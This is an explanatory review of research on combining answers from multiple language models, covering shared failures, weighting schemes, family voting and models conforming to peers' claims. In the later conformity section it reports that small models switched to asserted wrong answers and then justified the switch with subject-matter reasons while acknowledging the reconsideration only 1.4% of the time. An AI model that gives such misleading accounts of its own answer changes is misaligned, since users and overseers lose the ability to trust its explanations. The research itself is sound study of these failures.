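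| | Co-failure rate | Ceiling | Best model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's main task, nine judges | 5.1% | 94.9% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 1.6% | 98.4% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The 15 models in the Colombian vote averaged 75% accuracy. A majority of 15 independent voters with that average would be right about 98% of the time, so weak members alone do not explain the result. Manrique and colleagues found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both tests, at least one model usually had the right answer, but the vote failed to select it.

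A test set gives only an estimate of β, but the standard Clopper–Pearson method can use the count of joint failures to set a lower limit on it. Suppose every model fails on K of n randomly drawn questions. The lower limit is the value of β at which K or more joint failures would occur only 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, no rule that picks a member's answer can be more accurate than one minus that limit on questions of the same kind. Kohli found 51 joint failures in 1,000 items, which gives a lower limit of 4.0% and a ceiling of 96.0%. The five joint failures in the Colombian test give a lower limit of about 0.65%, so the ceiling is about 99.35%, which is too high to rule out much. A developer can do this calculation before building a router or choosing a voting rule. To certify the largest possible gain over the best model, the developer also has to allow for uncertainty in that model's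 accuracy.

Flaws in the test cause some joint failures, so the count does not measure only the models' own mistakes. Of the five Colombian questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. The right answers to the other two were "both" and "none", which models tended to avoid in favor of a more specific option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar mixture of causes in MMLU-Pro, where all 37 models tested missed 160 of over 12,000 questions. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

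The format of a test also affects β. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would miss a question only 1.3% of the time. Random guesses are rarely right on open-ended questions, so a low co-failure rate on a multiple-choice exam may not carry over to the same questions without options.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β, the share of questions on which all the models fail together. In Kaniovski's best and worst cases for a majority vote of three, the voters have the same accuracy and pairwise correlation. But all three fail together on 10% of questions in the best case and never in the worst, so β does not predict the result of a vote either.

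The possible difference grows with the number of models. For example, two pools can both have models that are wrong 24% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.17 between every pair. In the first pool, every model is wrong on the same 5% of questions, and each errs independently 20% of the time on the rest. In the second, the probability of error varies from question to question, following a beta distribution with parameters 1.2 and 3.8, and the models err independently with that probability on each question.

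| Models in the pool | Co-failure rate, 5% impossible questions | Co-failure rate, smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.2% |

No pairwise analysis could distinguish these pools, so measuring the co-failure rate requires counting the questions that all the models miss.

### Hard questions or shared misconceptions?

Models could fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. The same pattern of errors lowers a vote's accuracy by the same amount whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If models share a misconception because they learned from the same text or from similar human preferences, a model trained on different data might correct it. If a question is hard for any model, the group needs more capable models or more evidence.

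Kohli concludes that item difficulty explains little of why judges make the same mistakes. Kohli sorted the items of the main task into three groups by how much the hundred human annotators disagreed, measured each judge's pattern of errors within each group, and simulated judges who made those errors independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Shared difficulty explained 6.8% of this shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups. On the other datasets it explained up to about a third. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

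Zinner (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a briefing on the website Future Shock. Zinner used data on 395 models and 27,842 questions, and adjusted for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, choosing the values that best fit the models' own answers. The median pair of models had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.498 before the adjustment and a residual correlation of −0.018 after it. These are different statistics, so the drop between them doesn't show exactly how much of the agreement was due to difficulty. A new panel of ten models, tested on 1,500 new questions, still had a small positive correlation of 0.068.

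The two ways of measuring difficulty can give opposite results for the same answers. Suppose several models answer 100 questions. On 90 of them, each model errs independently 10% of the time. The other ten concern a myth that was common in every model's training text, and all the models repeat it. People find these ten questions no harder than the rest. Any two models' errors then have a correlation of 0.47. If difficulty is measured by human disagreement, it explains none of this correlation, because all the questions are equally difficult. Difficulty measured from the models' answers explains nearly all of it, since the ten questions then count as extremely difficult.

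Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same sensitivity in real data. They reanalyzed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers). Most pairs of models looked strongly correlated under the assumption that all questions were equally difficult, but the correlations shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative, once they estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers. Their method treats each answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty, so a wrong option that many models choose counts as difficult to avoid. The adjustment can therefore also remove from the measured correlation the agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured.

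A second experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests that adjusting for difficulty can hide real overlap. They began with only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, and found that these appeared almost uncorrelated after the adjustment. As they added models from other companies and estimated difficulty again, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. Without other companies' models that succeed where OpenAI's fail, the method cannot distinguish questions that are hard in general from those that are hard only for OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues found the same pattern among 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes.

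A sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain away any correlation between models' mistakes. If an analyst allows a separate type of question for each pattern of right and wrong answers across the models, the type fully determines which models succeed, and no correlation remains. Finding almost no correlation after adjusting for difficulty is therefore weak evidence that models fail independently, unless the analyst has other grounds for choosing that measure of difficulty.

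Human disagreement has the opposite weakness, because questions that are hard for models are often not hard for people. *RIDE* (2025) compared 35 models' error rates on 2,000 math problems with human difficulty ratings and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' chances of answering school test questions correctly with human test takers' success rates. Even on the set of questions where the two matched best, correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Kohli's groups may therefore mix questions that are easy for models with hard ones, and the simulation would then attribute the resulting correlation to something other than difficulty.

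Kohli's estimate of the role of difficulty is therefore probably too low, and Zinner's is probably too high. The choice of measure could account for much of their disagreement, but the studies also differ in their models, questions and the quantity to be explained. A direct test would apply both measures to the same answers, from a pool that includes models with very different training, but none of these studies did that.

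The Hugging Face data offer some evidence that shared mistakes have causes beyond question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters lined up better with the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family, than with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, neither of which they matched. The developer alone is a much poorer guide to which models fail together. Zinner's clusters of models that failed together hardly matched their developers, and Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The most correlated pair on Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

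## Can diversity or better weighting repair shared mistakes?

A developer whose models make the same mistakes can change how much each vote counts or change which models vote. Changing the weights is easier because it uses answers the developer already has, but for Kohli's nine judges, no stable weighting method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

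### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Weighting judges by accuracy normally requires an answer key. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that doesn't need one. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and scores each judge against them. It then recalculates how likely each answer is, giving more weight to judges that scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The method also estimates which wrong answers each judge tends to give, so it can correct for a judge that answers "contradiction" too often.

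Agreement can reveal accuracy because accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose there are two equally common answers, and two judges with independent errors are right with probabilities x and y. If they agree on a share a of the questions, then

2a − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

Three judges form three pairs, which give three such equations. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%.

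The same equations give badly wrong results when judges err together. Suppose A and B are copies of a model that is right 70% of the time, and C is an independent model that is right 80% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 62% of questions. The equations then estimate an accuracy of 100% for A and B and 62% for C. The Dawid–Skene method would always follow the copies and be right 70% of the time, less often than C alone.

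Real judges are not exact copies of each other, and weighting their votes has had mixed results. In Kohli's main task, Dawid–Skene lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, but it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% when the judges chose the likelier of two explanations. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (*CARE*, 2026) found larger differences with panels of 11 to 20 small models. They also tested two versions of their method, CARE, which accounts for biases that judges share.

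| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Better of two summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Preferred Reddit reply | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| More helpful of two replies | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer of two replies | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |

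CARE treats the judges' scores as the product of several hidden factors, including the true quality of the work and others that might be its length or style. CARE-SVD estimates these factors from the correlations between judges. CARE-Tensor also sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent, and compares all three groups together. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six tasks, but CARE-SVD lost to the majority vote on three, so a developer still has to choose the right version.

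Neither version can identify from the scores alone which hidden factor is quality. CARE assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest shared variation. If a shared preference for long answers affected the scores more than quality did, CARE would treat that preference as quality. When this assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, which would serve as a small answer key.

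Knowing each judge's exact accuracy would not solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that a weighted majority vote can fall short of the best possible rule when hidden factors affect several judges or when their votes depend directly on one another.

### One vote per family

If related models tend to err together, a simple remedy is to stop large families from outvoting small ones. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this with 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. Five of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families.

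In Bugaud's method, each family first settles on one answer by a vote that gives its more accurate members more weight. The families then vote, again weighted by accuracy. Bugaud gives three conditions under which this should beat a flat vote of all the models:

- Errors are more correlated within families than between them.
- Every family is right more than half the time.
- The families differ in size, so that a flat vote gives the largest one too much influence.

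These conditions are a useful guide but not a guarantee. Suppose one family has five nearly identical models that are right 90% of the time, and two other families each have one model that is right 55% of the time. If each model gets one vote, the large family decides the result, which is right 90% of the time. If each family gets one vote instead and the families err independently, accuracy falls to 75%. Bugaud's accuracy weights prevent this, but estimating them requires questions with known answers.

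The benefits were small in practice. On VQAv2, a test with everyday questions about photographs, 2.5% of the questions were "misleading", meaning the best model was right but the majority was wrong. Family voting scored 26% on these, while a flat vote with accuracy weights scored 0%, almost by definition. But family voting lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of questions that both the best model and the majority got right. Over all the questions, it scored about 0.1 points lower than the flat vote.

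A version that gave strong families even more weight gained 0.49 points on VQAv2 but lost 0.60 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. The best models at this were in the Qwen2.5-VL family, and two models from other families were right less than half the time, so reducing the Qwen2.5-VL family's influence lowered the score. Bugaud got more consistent results from a milder correction, which reduces each model's weight according to the size of its family and increases it if the family has a strong member. This correction gained 0.17 to 0.31 points on each of the three tests.

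Family voting helps less when models from different families are almost as correlated as models from the same family, as Kohli's judges were. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Having two fewer judges would alone have reduced it to about 2.09. The rest of the drop occurred because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

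### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting cannot select a correct answer that only a few voters give if those voters appear unreliable. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that sometimes can. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of people say yes and predict that 95% of the crowd will agree. The other 20% say no. They know the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. Since 20% actually say no, "no" is surprisingly popular.

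To see why this works, suppose people know that 80% of the crowd would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 95% if it were. Anyone unsure which is true will predict between 80% and 95%. The average prediction will therefore be above the actual 80% if Philadelphia is not the capital and below the actual 95% if it is, so in both cases the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than predicted.

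The surprisingly popular rule needs some voters who know the truth and expect the others to miss it, and language models may lack such a minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would answer yes to each question. The models predicted one another's answers much better than they identified the truth, and the rule did not consistently improve accuracy.

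The paper's results on its hardest test, 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, are confusing. The main text reports 80% accuracy from choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer, but the appendix describes large gains from choosing the surprisingly popular answer itself. Single answers from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so almost any rule that often overturned the majority would have looked good.

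### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ai and colleagues proposed two alternatives to majority voting. The first, Optimal Weight, extends the earlier two-answer formula to K possible answers by giving a model that is right with probability x a weight of ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). With four answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 3.30 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 1.95. Two of the weaker models can therefore outvote the stronger one, which they could not do with two answers. Independent mistakes are less likely to match when there are three wrong answers instead of one, so agreement is better evidence.

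If nobody knows the models' accuracies, one can estimate them from how often the models agree, much as in the Dawid–Skene method. The second proposal, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses agreement rates directly. It calculates from past answers how likely each model is to give a particular answer given another model's answer, rather than asking the models for predictions.

In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, models 1 and 2 are always right, while models 3 and 4 guess between two options. Suppose 1 and 2 answer "true" and 3 and 4 answer "false", so a majority vote is tied. The expected number of votes for "true", given what each model's peers answered, is 2.33, largely because models 1 and 2 always agree. The actual two votes fall short of this, so the ordinary surprisingly popular rule picks "false". The inverse rule calculates the expected votes as if each model's peers had given the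 opposite answer. That lowers the expected number to 1.67, which the two votes exceed, so the inverse rule correctly picks "true".

The inverse rule thus rewards models that usually agree, which makes sense if they agree because they are accurate, but copies also agree. Suppose models 1 and 2 are instead copies of a model that is right 60% of the time, while models 3 and 4 are independent and right 70% of the time. The copies answer "true" and the others answer "false". Under the inverse rule, the expected number of votes for "true" is 1.72. The actual number is two, so the rule picks "true", which has only a 22% chance of being right. Under the ordinary rule, the expected number is 2.28, so the rule picks "false", the more likely answer.

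Ai and colleagues' main theorems assume that errors are independent given the right answer, which excludes copies. They also assume that the order of the options does not affect the models and, for the inverse rule, that every model does at least as well as guessing. Under these conditions, they prove that Optimal Weight is the best possible rule and that the inverse rule gives the right answer a larger average lead than a majority vote does. The ordinary surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does.

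Both results extend to questions of varying difficulty, assuming that every model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, however hard the question. The extension therefore covers questions that are hard for all the models, but not questions where a shared misconception makes a wrong answer the most likely one.

Four models from different families chose the better of two chatbot replies, answered MMLU questions, and predicted which women would drop out of a telephone health program for mothers in India. On this real data, the new rules beat the majority vote on all three tasks without using an answer key, but the gains were modest.

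| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Maternal health | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

### Why agreement works on some questions

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether agreement among models helps at all. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 answers from each model and combined them by majority vote, by the surprisingly popular rule, and by three rules that used the models' stated confidence or their predictions of the vote. None consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but changed the other four models' accuracy by at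 most 2.2 points. On the commonsense questions, voting lowered accuracy by more than 20 points for three of the four models tested. Pooling answers from all the models did not reliably help either.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among twelve solutions that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. In the "jury" method, Qwen and three models from other companies each solved the problem separately, and their most common answer decided which solution to choose. On all seven tests, this scored higher than taking the most common of Qwen's twelve answers, although the 2.6-point gain on GPQA could be due to chance.

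| Test | Most common of 12 answers | Jury | Best possible choice | Whole jury agrees on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

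The first five tests are mostly mathematics, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so the 20-point gain on the 2024 test amounts to six problems.

Much of the difference between the studies comes from question format. On a yes-or-no question, all the models that are wrong give the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider this the most favorable format for voting, but it removes the advantage that a right answer has on open-ended problems, where models that are wrong can give different answers.

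Liu gives a formula for how much the scattering of wrong answers matters. The chance that all M models agree on a wrong answer is the chance that they are all wrong multiplied by s^M, where s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3. In Liu's model, they are all wrong on 6.6% of problems. With the same accuracies and correlation, they agree on a wrong answer 4.3% of the time if s is 0.9, but only 0.17% of the time if s is 0.4.

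The models also reached their answers differently. Liu's jurors worked through each problem, so correct derivations could lead them to the same answer, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' basic prompt asked for just "yes" or "no". Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics because an outside check, such as a proof checker, can reject wrong ones. Liu's jury had no such check, so agreement can be useful without one. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that when several models erred on a set of mathematics competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

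The results also depend on the choice of questions. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models of the time could answer, which favors questions with tempting wrong answers. On the questions about future events, single answers were right about half the time. The models may have had no useful evidence to combine, in which case this result is weak evidence about shared mistakes.

Liu's choice of candidates also affects the comparison. The jury could only pick from Qwen's twelve solutions, which included a right answer on 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. The jurors' own most common answer, used directly, was right on 70.0%. Some of the jury's advantage over Qwen may therefore come from adding stronger models. In another comparison that held accuracy and panel size fixed, panels of different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. But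 Liu acknowledges that the jury does not beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

Agreement can also help a developer decide when a system should not answer. Liu's four jurors all agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. In some of the GPQA errors, every model had applied the same textbook convention where it did not fit.

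### Choosing models that fail differently

Adding different models can remove errors that more samples of one model cannot. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the models' estimates beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Sampling at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any one model's typical guess.

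Diversity helps only if the added models are good enough. When Kohli removed the nine judges one at a time, the panel's accuracy rose in six cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were highly correlated with those of two other judges. Finding such a judge this way requires an answer key.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose diverse models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together. A compression program stores repeated patterns only once, so two responses with similar structure take up less space together than two unrelated ones. They repeated the measurement on scrambled copies and adjusted for the result to remove the effects of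 a response's length and the characters it contains.

Models that were further apart on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after adjusting for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning, but weakened to −0.11 when Tieman and Markou used a stronger method of comparing meanings.

They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. If no answer got at least three of the five votes, the group abstained. They compared these groups with randomly chosen groups of similar ability.

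| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Diversity prevented about one wrong answer in ten, and the diverse groups answered most of those questions correctly instead. The gain depended on the voting rule. When an answer needed four of the five votes, the diverse groups abstained more often but were no more accurate when they did answer. Tieman and Markou attribute the small effect partly to the limited diversity of the available models. The 38 models came from 20 providers, but their responses were similar in meaning and varied only modestly in structure.

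## Do models treat a repeated claim as new evidence?

The votes described so far mostly combined answers that models gave separately. In many systems, though, a model sees the others' answers before giving its own. Those answers can be useful evidence, but they also let one model's mistake spread to models that would have been right on their own.

### How rational judges copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that mistakes can spread this way even among people who reason perfectly. In its model, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private signal and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

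Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. The first person follows their signal. The second person follows theirs if it matches the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two signals then cancel out. If both choose "true", the first choice multiplies the odds of "true" by 7/3, or 2.33. The second multiplies them by only 1.31, because it may have come from a coin toss. Together they multiply the odds by 3.05, which outweighs a third person's signal for "false". The third person therefore chooses "true" whatever their signal. The fourth knows this, so they learn nothing from the third choice and are in the same position. Everyone after that also chooses "true". Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*.

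The first two people are both right 59.5% of the time and both wrong 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The chance that an endless sequence settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A thousand people choosing in sequence are right 75% of the time, only slightly more often than one person alone. A vote on their separate judgments would almost never be wrong. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently found that people who rationally follow others can leave the group worse off.

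The trap depends on people seeing earlier choices without the signals behind them. If they could see all the earlier signals, evidence would keep accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary signals would overturn an early mistake. Cascades are also fragile. In the 70% example, publishing a single contrary signal would make the next person's own signal matter again. A chain of AI agents that passes on only its conclusions could fall into the same trap, so agents should pass on their evidence too.

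### Mistaking repetition for agreement

Rational observers of a cascade know that its later choices add little evidence. Someone who sees the first ten people all choose "true" should put the probability of "true" at 75%. An observer who counts the choices as ten independent signals would put it above 99.9%. That mistake is an extreme case of what DeMarzo and colleagues call persuasion bias, the failure to allow for repetition.

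People are more prone to this error when they have a lot to remember. Weaver (2007) describes an experiment in which observers learned which members of a group had which traits. Those who saw 64 pairs of names and traits confused a trait repeated for one member with a trait shared by several members, while those who saw only 16 pairs were better at telling the two apart.

A language model can see every message and still count one source several times. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to multiple reports of the same trial, even when they could recognize the connection. The study tested recognition and judgment in separate conversations, so a model may not have considered the connection when it weighed the reports. Telling models to count each source once would not fully solve the problem, because they would discard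 whatever a second noisy report adds, as in Shao and colleagues' example of three reports.

### A wrong answer that nobody gave

Experiments on conformity, in which a model switches to its peers' answer, usually attribute each claim to a speaker. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the claim from the speaker in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets. Each model then saw six lines asserting the wrong option it had rated most likely, and answered again. In one version, the lines repeated "The answer is B" without a speaker. In the others, they came from numbered people, named peers or a panel of expert professors.

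Hu and Qu also ran two controls with no peers and no asserted answer, to measure how often a model changes its answer anyway. One asked the model to double-check its answer, and the other showed it six neutral reminders, such as reviewing the question carefully. The table gives the share of right answers the models abandoned when the lines were wrong, and the share of wrong answers they corrected when the lines were right.

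| Text before the second answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six lines, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of six experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity occurred even when the lines were not attributed to anyone. Attributing them to an expert panel increased the effect by 13 percentage points, while attributing them to numbered people reduced it by 9. The models were about as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one.

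The exact wording mattered little. The models still abandoned 65.9% of their right answers when the six lines were paraphrased, and asserting a randomly chosen wrong option lowered the rate only to 60.7%. The rate fell to 15.2% when the lines named an option that did not exist. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference raised it to 80.4%, as high as with the expert panel. In a smaller test with two of the models, lines labeled as an unrelated random string still overturned 52% of right answers, compared with 85% to 99% for lines attributed to a person, a database, an expert or a reference.

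Some of these changes probably reflect confusion rather than belief in the claim. When the six unattributed lines repeated the *right* answer, models that had already given it still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. With the answer options hidden, two models abandoned 75.4% of their right answers after reading the wrong answer, but they also abandoned about 49% when simply asked to double-check.

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, again with two models. They either repeated the same unattributed line or attributed each line to a different named speaker. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models abandoned.

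| | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One unattributed line changed more answers than any number of named speakers did, so the number of agreeing voices in a transcript is a poor guide to how much they will sway a model. The line's effect fell as it was repeated more, and Hu and Qu suggest this is because many identical lines start to look suspicious. The decline does not fit well with their broader hypothesis that models treat repetitions as accumulating independent evidence. The results suggest instead that the models gave far too much weight to a single unsupported assertion.

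A model that has changed its answer in this way gives little sign of it. Before seeing the lines, the models gave an average probability of 0.90 to the right answers they later abandoned, and afterward they gave 0.92 to the wrong answers that replaced them. A pooling rule that gives confident models more weight would therefore not filter out these errors. When Hu and Qu asked the models to justify changes that followed unattributed lines, the models gave reasons about the subject matter in 95% of the explanations and acknowledged reconsidering the answer in only 1.4%.

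### Do frontier models do the same?

Results from models this small may not apply to the best current ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Solomon Asch was a psychologist who found in the 1950s that people often repeated a group's obviously wrong judgment about the length of a line.

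Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it favored. It then chose between words for the same blank, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. When that word was also one of the model's favorites, reading that one participant had picked it raised that word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points on average, and reading that ten had picked it raised the share by 49. The first five participants accounted for almost all of the increase. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for words that the model had never written but that were close in meaning to its favorite, and zero for words with a very different meaning.

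Bayes' rule would partly predict this pattern. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 raises a probability of 40% to 73%, but a probability of 1% to only 4%. Peers should therefore matter most when a model is undecided. Also, several words fit each blank, so switching was not necessarily a mistake.

The frontier models respond to invented peers, but none shifted by more than 2 points toward a word with a very different meaning. Hu and Qu's small models, however, adopted even randomly chosen wrong options. This difference could come from the models or the tasks. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test an answer attributed to no one, so we can't tell from their results how much of the shift depended on the peers. Hu and Qu's figure of 66.5% is not a reliable estimate for frontier models.

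### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models that fall between these two groups, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options), first alone and then after reading scripted answers from peers. The table shows how often the models replaced a right answer with the peers' wrong one.

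| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, expressing certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, each giving a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Models changed their answers more often when more peers gave a wrong answer, but less often when those peers claimed to be certain. A model's size did not predict how often it conformed, but its accuracy did on the two multiple-choice tests. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models conformed more in subjects where their average accuracy was lower (correlation −0.92).

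Lucky guesses account for some of the conformity, since a model has little reason to keep an answer it guessed. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, the models still changed 14.7% of these correct answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

However, following the group can be reasonable. On SimpleQA, the models were right only 9.4% of the time on their own, so a model given this figure would have good reason to defer to four agreeing peers. In the experiment, the peers' agreement was not evidence that their answer was right, because Hussain and Nielbo had written the answers, but the models had no access to that information.

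For this reason, Hussain and Nielbo measured both *resistance*, how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity*, how often a model with a wrong answer adopts the right one when its peers have it. Without special instructions, resistance was 74.9% and receptivity was 59.6% on MMLU. On SimpleQA, resistance was 17.8% and receptivity was 94.3%.

Hussain and Nielbo then tested six methods of reducing conformity. Four came from earlier work: Question Distillation, Empowered Persona, Reflection and Devil's Advocate, which adds a peer who gives a different wrong answer. The other two are their own. Anchored Reconsideration tells the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it can name, and Reasoning First has it work through the question before answering. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

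| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning First | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

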